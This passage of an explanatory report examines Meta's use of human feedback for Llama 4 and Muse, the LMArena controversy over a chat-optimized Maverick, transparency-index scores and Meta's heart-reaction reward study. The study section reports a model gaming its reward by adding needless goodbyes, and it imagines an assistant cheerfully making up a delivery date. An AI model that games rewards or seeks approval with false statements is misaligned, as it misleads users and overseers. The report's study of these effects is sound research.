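However, this is evidence about human labels only if people labeled the pairs. Meta had made some of Llama 3's image pairs without annotators and could have done the same here. It could also have asked annotators to compare responses to prompts on which the model still did badly, which would fit the phrase "corner cases". Since DPO was the final stage, no later training could undo what the model learned from it, so a small number of human labels might have had a noticeable effect.

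The greatest uncertainty is about the source of the rewards in online reinforcement learning, the main stage of post-training. A program can reward correct math without any annotator, but the reward for a good apology needs another source, such as a model acting as a judge or a reward model trained on human comparisons. If Meta used such a reward model, annotators' preferences could have influenced Llama 4 more than Llama 3, because the reward model would have scored responses throughout training instead of picking one of 10 to 30 responses.

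Meta gives a few clues about Behemoth's rewards. It chose hard prompts by looking at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses passes. If each response passes with probability p, independently of the others, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Meta also dropped prompts with "zero advantage" during training. In a common form of online reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the average for the group. If every response gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. When a program marks each response right or wrong, the chance of this is

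p^k + (1 − p)^k.

If the model answers a prompt correctly half the time, eight responses will be all correct or all incorrect less than 1 percent of the time. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, or only 5 percent, this happens 66 percent of the time, and dropping those prompts saves a lot of computing.

Both methods make the most sense when a response clearly passes or fails. A reward model might score two apologies 2.1 and 1.3, and it would almost never score eight exactly the same. So automatic checks or a pass-or-fail judge probably supplied many of Behemoth's rewards. Meta also mixed prompts from several capabilities in each batch, but the results it reported were for "math, reasoning, and coding". Meta doesn't explain how it rewarded good conversation for Behemoth or for the two models it released.

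Human comparisons therefore probably played a smaller part in teaching Llama 4 to reason and write code. The documents give no good reason to think that the influence of human comparisons fell for conversation, which made up most of Llama 3's comparisons. The documents also don't contain enough information to estimate how many labels Meta collected.

### The score of 1417

Meta used one figure based on human preferences to promote Llama 4. It wrote that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a website where the public compares AI models.

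Anyone can type a prompt there and receive responses from two anonymous models. The user votes for the better one or declares a tie. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, LMArena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the strength of each opponent into account. On the usual scale, if one model's score is d points above another's, the chance that it wins is

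1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. The function that converts a lead into a win rate is, apart from its scale, the same sigmoid that Meta used to train its reward models on annotators' choices.

Unlike Meta's annotators, LMArena's voters choose their own prompts, follow no guidelines, take no entrance test and don't rate how strong their preference is. A high score means that visitors to the site liked a model's responses, and those visitors may have different priorities from the annotators Meta trained.

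The 1417 score put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Researchers then noticed that Meta had said in small print that this version was "optimized for conversationality". Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimized version that "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge noted that Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

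LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that the version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd on April 12. It added that differences in score between models were often marginal, so the fall of 30 places may reflect only a small difference in score.

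Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions in benchmark tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this and blamed uneven quality on early problems with the software that ran the models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as summarized in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account fits what happened on LMArena and doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since choosing a special model for a test is different from training on its questions.

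### How the arena version differed

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured the difference between the two versions. They couldn't run the arena version, so they took the responses LMArena had released and generated responses to the same prompts with the public version. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to judge which response in each pair showed more of a given trait.

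Their measure, called strength, is the share of pairs in which the arena version showed more of the trait minus the share in which the public version did. It ranges from −1 to 1, and ties count toward neither share.

| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
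| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The arena version gave the more verbose response in at least 97 percent of pairs. It was also slightly worse at following instructions about format, so it might have handled a request for a two-sentence apology poorly.

Arena voters tend to reward some of the same habits. In 10,000 conversations from the summer of 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that structured formatting and verbosity had the strongest positive links with winning votes, at 0.17 and 0.16, followed by factual correctness at 0.11. The Decoder reported that the arena version fell from second place to fifth under style control, an LMArena setting that adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting. Style therefore explains part of its success, but not all of it.

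The style of this version doesn't establish that Meta trained it on human preferences, or on arena votes in particular, because other judges have similar preferences. In the MultiPref dataset, Findeis and colleagues found a link between verbosity and preference of 0.30 to 0.32 for expert annotators, 0.37 for non-experts, and 0.38 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A model trained on the judgments of paid annotators, or of another model with no people involved, could have become just as wordy.

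The two versions of Maverick suggest that Meta could push the model much further toward what arena voters liked than it did in the released weights. Meta hasn't said whether the versions differed in their preference data, reinforcement learning rewards, system prompt or something else.

### Testing 27 versions in private

The experimental version was one of many. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 arena comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, all tested in March. Google had the next most, with 10. LMArena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. Their conference abstract for *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes, without naming Meta, one company that tested 27 versions before making one public, which ranked second.

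Private testing gave Meta human feedback on Llama 4 while it was still choosing what to release. Even if Meta never trained on the votes, choosing the version that voters liked best would let their preferences shape the result. This feedback is crude, though, because picking one of 27 versions conveys at most log₂ 27, or about 4.8, bits of information, while each of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons could convey up to one bit.

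Singh and colleagues point out that companies that run their models on their own servers can keep all the prompts arena users send to those models, in addition to learning the final scores. To test how useful such data could be, the researchers raised its share of a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about scores from real voters. The experiment also doesn't establish whether Meta trained on any arena data.

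The main dispute was over how much private testing inflates scores. Every score is partly luck, because it depends on which users voted and which opponents the model faced. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be inflated by luck. Rejection sampling has a similar problem, because choosing the response with the highest reward model score tends to select one that the reward model overrates.

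Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of testing multiple versions, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, a number that didn't come from the arena. LMArena's own analysis estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank toward zero as new votes came in.

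The researchers also tested this on the real site by submitting the same model twice without telling LMArena. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish will still choose 1069. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this excess, which may be why LMArena's estimate is lower.

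Luck of this kind probably had little to do with Maverick's fall to 32nd place, because the two versions clearly behaved differently. Private testing also helps a company find a version that arena voters actually prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. This argument holds only if the company then releases the model that earned the score.

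Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper. They argued that only a few companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena denied favoring anyone. It said its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025.

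LMArena also said that it published scores only for publicly released models. This answer disappointed Willison because it did not address the incentive for companies to submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. The answer also does not fit Maverick well, since the version that scored 1417 was not the one people could download.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. An April 2026 version of the policy labels scores from these tests as preliminary until the public release. Arena also requires at least 30 days of access to the model. If the public model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Under these rules, Arena would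 have removed the experimental Maverick after finding that Meta had released a different model.

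## What Meta has disclosed since, and how outsiders score it

After releasing Llama 4, Meta answered a questionnaire about it from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, who score AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models, giving one point for each sufficient answer.

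### Three questions about human data

Three of the questions concern the people who create training data. Meta answered "Not disclosed" to all three and scored zero on each. The table shows what would have earned each point, according to the scored copy of Meta's answers that Stanford CRFM published.

| Question | What Meta had to disclose | Example of a sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of new human-generated data | The five largest sources by volume | An in-house annotation team and one named vendor |
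| Instructions for creating the data | What Meta told each source to do, including any vendor that manages annotators itself | The instructions given to the team and to the vendor |
| Labor practices | Pay, every country with at least 25 percent of the workers, and labor protections | A US team paid $20 an hour, and a vendor's workers in Kenya paid 15,000 shillings a month, with protections against toxic content |

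The points were fairly easy to earn. Meta could have earned the one for sources by naming its main vendors, and even the one for labor practices by stating that it didn't know how its vendors treated their workers. None of the three questions covers how many comparisons a company collected or how often its annotators agreed, so Meta could have received full marks while leaving out much of what it published for Llama 2.

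Meta left out some information it had already published. It wrote "Not disclosed" when asked for the training stages, although its release post describes SFT, online reinforcement learning and DPO. It quoted the model card's statement about human-generated data from vendors, but only when answering a question about the model's tone. The total score therefore depends partly on how carefully Meta filled in the form, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's effort considerably affects its score.

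Filling in the form better wouldn't have changed the three zeros, though, because neither the post nor the card names a vendor as a source of data or includes any annotator instructions. Meta also had a chance to add information after seeing its initial scores, a stage at which companies gained 9.7 points on average.

### Meta's total score

Meta scored 31 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 60 in 2024 and 54 in 2023. One passage in the 2025 paper gives the score as 28, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by four of the index's authors, confirms 31. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that Meta ranked first of ten companies in the first edition, which scored it on Llama 2. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta has fallen from first to last.

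The scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the questions for 2025. They kept only 9 of the old questions unchanged, adapted others into 36 questions and added 55 new ones. They also made several questions stricter. But the new questions can't explain the whole decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), of the nine companies scored in both years, four fell by less than 10 points and two rose. IBM was 4 points ahead of Meta in 2024 and 64 points ahead in 2025.

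Only 8 of the 29 points Meta lost came from the part of the index that covers data, computing and training methods. But Wan and colleagues list "instructions for creating data", along with the stages of training and their objectives, as questions on which Meta used to disclose enough and no longer does.

The index can't show when Meta stopped disclosing this information, because the researchers never scored the Llama 3 paper, which already left out Meta's annotation guidelines. The 2024 edition appeared in May, two months before that paper, and the Meta disclosure that Wan and colleagues quote from that edition comes from the Llama 2 paper. The next edition scored Llama 4.

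Many of Meta's competitors also disclose little about their data. Meta earned 4 of the 12 points for data acquisition, or 33 percent, close to the average of 31 percent. Google also earned 4, Anthropic 3 and OpenAI 1, while IBM earned all 12. Meta earned its points for listing its general methods of getting data, identifying its web crawler, naming the Meta products whose data it used, and explaining how it notified their users.

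### California's training-data law

On a public page about its training data, Meta gives one more hint about human feedback. It writes that it trains its models mostly on unlabeled data, and that any labels might show "sentiment, topic, safety, relevance, image captions or human ratings".

A human rating could be an annotator's preference between two responses, a score for one response or a judgment of a photograph's quality, and Meta doesn't specify which. The word "might" also leaves open whether any particular model was trained on such ratings. The page covers all of Meta's generative AI, including its openly released models, so readers can't tell from it what Meta used for Llama 4.

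The page appears to be Meta's response to a California law, AB 2013, although Meta mentions neither the law nor the state. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the law required developers to post documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, whether or not users pay. Developers must also post documentation before releasing a new system or substantially modifying an old one.

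The law's text, available in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists 12 items for the summary, and Meta's page has 12 matching headings. They cover:

- the sources, purpose, amount and types of data
- intellectual property, and any purchases or licenses
- personal information and aggregated consumer information
- cleaning and other processing
- the dates of collection and first use
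- synthetic data

The law is also why Meta mentions ratings. Developers must describe the types of labels in any labeled datasets they use. This can apply to preference data because the law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, as the National Law Review notes.

Meta answers every heading, but in very general terms. It says it generally trains models on "trillions of tokens", and it gives no date of first use because it adds data continuously. The law requires only a "high-level summary" and allows general ranges for the amount of data. Whether Meta's answers are specific enough is a legal question.

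AB 2013 doesn't require a developer to publish its instructions to annotators, their pay or how often they agreed with each other, so even a much fuller answer could leave out most of what outsiders want to know about annotation. A developer could comply by describing its labels as "human preferences between two responses" and giving a rough total.

### Learning from heart reactions

Meta's most detailed account of human feedback since Llama 3 is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han, Chen and colleagues, all at Meta. They trained a model to write responses that users of the Meta AI assistant would mark with a heart. The paper appeared in May 2025, a month after Llama 4, but the experiments used Llama 3 models, and the paper doesn't describe how Meta trained Llama 4.

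They argue that trained annotators following a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. A heart comes directly from a user, but it contains less information than an annotator's comparison because it applies to only one response. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages.

The team chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of first-day responses that received a heart was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5 percent for a thumbs-up. This is only a correlation. People who already like an assistant may both give more hearts and return more often.

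The method used three reward models:

- **Hearts.** This model estimated the probability that a response would receive a heart. The team trained it on a million examples, 10 percent of which had one. At the usual rate, it would take about 100 million messages to collect that many hearts.
- **Helpfulness.** This model learned from annotators' preference pairs, which the team calls "highly similar in distribution" to those behind Llama 3's main reward model.
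- **Safety.** This model learned from expert annotators' comparisons of responses to adversarial prompts.

The helpfulness model shows that Meta was still using comparisons like Llama 3's for research in 2025. The team doesn't report how many comparisons it used or whether they were new.

Starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, the team repeatedly generated four responses to a prompt, used the reward models to select one and trained the chat model on it. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The team trained three models this way, with the weight for hearts set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and the weights for helpfulness and safety kept at 0.7 and 0.3. It then gave each model to a random group of Meta AI users and collected at least a million prompts from each group.

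| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase is statistically solid, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 37 percent, but small in absolute terms. About 128 of every 100,000 messages received a heart, compared with 100. The interval for the smaller increase runs from just under 1 percent to 19 percent, so that effect could be tiny.

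Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 16 percent, but that percentage means little if the scores come straight from a ranking loss, which sets no zero point. The difference of 0.25 is more informative because, under the sigmoid formula, it corresponds to annotators preferring the original model's response about 56 percent of the time. The drop was noticeable but modest, at least by the helpfulness model's scores.

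The model with the highest weight on hearts also learned to exploit the reward. Users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes at every turn of a conversation. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Hearts mainly rewarded a cheerful tone. The increases were largest in role-playing, relationship advice and casual chat, and the heart model was poor at telling accurate responses from inaccurate ones. If the assistant warmly tells the customer with the late parcel that it will come tomorrow, the customer might well give that reply a heart before learning that the date was made up. An annotator comparing the reply with one that asks for the order number would be more likely to notice the problem.

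The experiment therefore supports using both kinds of feedback. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' guidelines can leave out what users enjoy, but annotators also catch errors that users' reactions may not reveal. The heart model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely give one a heart, so the team relied on the annotator-trained safety model to counteract this.

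They also tested how much information is lost without a second response to compare. Using Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, they kept one response from each pair and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3 percent less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels still came from annotators who had seen both responses, so this doesn't mean that hearts are nearly as good as comparisons.

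Meta entered an enthusiastic version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, but there is no evidence that it trained that version on hearts, so these results may not explain its style. The arena version was also unusually wordy, whereas the strongest weighting on hearts shortened responses by 2 percent.

### What Meta discloses about Muse

*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's April announcement of the first model in the newer Muse family, does not mention annotators comparing responses, preference data or a reward model trained on human judgments.

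The announcement mentions one large group of people, the more than 1,000 physicians Meta worked with to "curate training data" for health questions. Meta doesn't say whether they wrote answers, chose between the model's responses or checked existing material, or how much data they produced.

Meta says reinforcement learning for Muse Spark rewards correct answers and penalizes long thinking. As with Llama 4, Meta doesn't explain how it rewards good conversation.

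Meta discloses slightly more in the European Union, where the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), updated in July, describes Muse Spark's data as "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel". This confirms that outside vendors worked on the data, which Meta didn't mention in its April announcement. Meta doesn't name the vendors. It uses the same sentence for text, images and audio, and "enriched" could cover anything from captioning photographs to comparing responses.

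Two other details in the summary could involve preferences. Meta lists "ratings" among the methods it used to prepare the data, without saying whether people or models gave them. It also used AI models to generate "ideal responses" for training, but doesn't explain how it decided that a response was ideal.

The longer documents accompanying Muse focus on evaluation. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents tests for catastrophic risks and discusses the model's general behavior. Its evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 includes a section in which Meta asks the model for its views on its training data and deployment.

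Outsiders also have less to examine in Muse Spark than they did in Llama. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta moved from releasing model weights to a closed model. Researchers can run a downloadable Llama model as often as they like and measure its behavior, as Findeis and colleagues did with Maverick, but they can study a closed model only through the access Meta provides.

### Meta's annotation vendors

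The best-documented fact about Meta's annotation vendors is that Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in one of them, Scale AI (Fortune, 2026). The deal valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale AI's cofounder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as its first chief AI officer and took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the new unit that later developed Muse.

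Meta's investment in Scale AI came two months after Llama 4 was released, so it reveals little about that model's data. It also does not show that Scale AI's annotators compared responses for any Llama model.

The size of the payment doesn't show how much Meta values human data, because Meta was also hiring Wang and reorganizing its AI work after Llama 4's poor reception. Scale AI could also supply test questions or written answers instead of preference labels.

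Meta's stake in Scale AI may weaken one possible reason for not reporting labor practices. A company that buys labels through a vendor may not know what the annotators earn, and it can earn credit on the transparency index for admitting this. Meta should find it easier to ask Scale AI now that it owns nearly half of the company, although its nonvoting stake doesn't let it decide how Scale AI treats its workers.

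### The case for publishing annotation details

The index makes the main public case for disclosure. Stanford HAI calls sharing information held inside AI companies "an essential public good" that supports corporate governance, oversight and harm reduction. Wan and colleagues add that information about training data helps researchers reproduce results, build on a model and interpret its test scores.

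They also connect disclosure to workers' rights, noting that human data work is an established subject of human-rights advocacy. Annotators may have to read disturbing material so that a model can learn to avoid it. Unless companies publish pay, locations and protections, outsiders can't easily check how vendors treat annotators.

These arguments are mostly general, but they apply strongly to preference annotation. A reward model learns what annotators were told to prefer, so without the guidelines, an outsider can't tell whether a model's cheerful tone comes from annotators' own tastes or Meta's instructions. Knowing how often annotators agreed would help other developers decide whether weak preferences are worth collecting, a question on which the published experiments still conflict.

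IBM earned every point for data, including all three for human-generated data, so a company can disclose this much. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand this information before they buy. It also estimated the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, so it probably had less to lose by explaining its methods than a company spending far more.

### The case for withholding them

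AI companies argue against disclosure mostly on commercial grounds. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic described the information as "proprietary" and said it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google warned that details about training data could help attackers poison the data by planting harmful examples for a model to learn from. It also argued that details about computing and model design could expose trade secrets and help outsiders reverse-engineer its models.

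Neither company was talking specifically about annotators. The poisoning argument applies somewhat to vendors' names, because someone who knew which vendor Meta used could try to get hired there and submit bad labels. It applies little to the total number of comparisons or the rate of agreement, which wouldn't help an attacker get access to the data.

The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for guidelines and prompts. These can contain years of decisions about what makes a good response, and a competitor could copy them without paying for the experiments behind them. Pay rates could also help a competitor hire away the best annotators. But Meta shared far more about annotation for Llama 2, so it evidently thought in 2023 that the benefits of disclosure outweighed the risk.

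Wan and colleagues suggest that the copyright lawsuits several developers face also discourage them from describing their training data. Companies are less likely to give this reason for secrecy themselves. It applies much more to books and websites than to comparisons that a developer paid people to make.

Contracts with vendors could also require confidentiality. A company can generally earn a point on the index by explaining clearly that a contract prevents it from answering, but Meta gave no explanation for its three zeros on human data.
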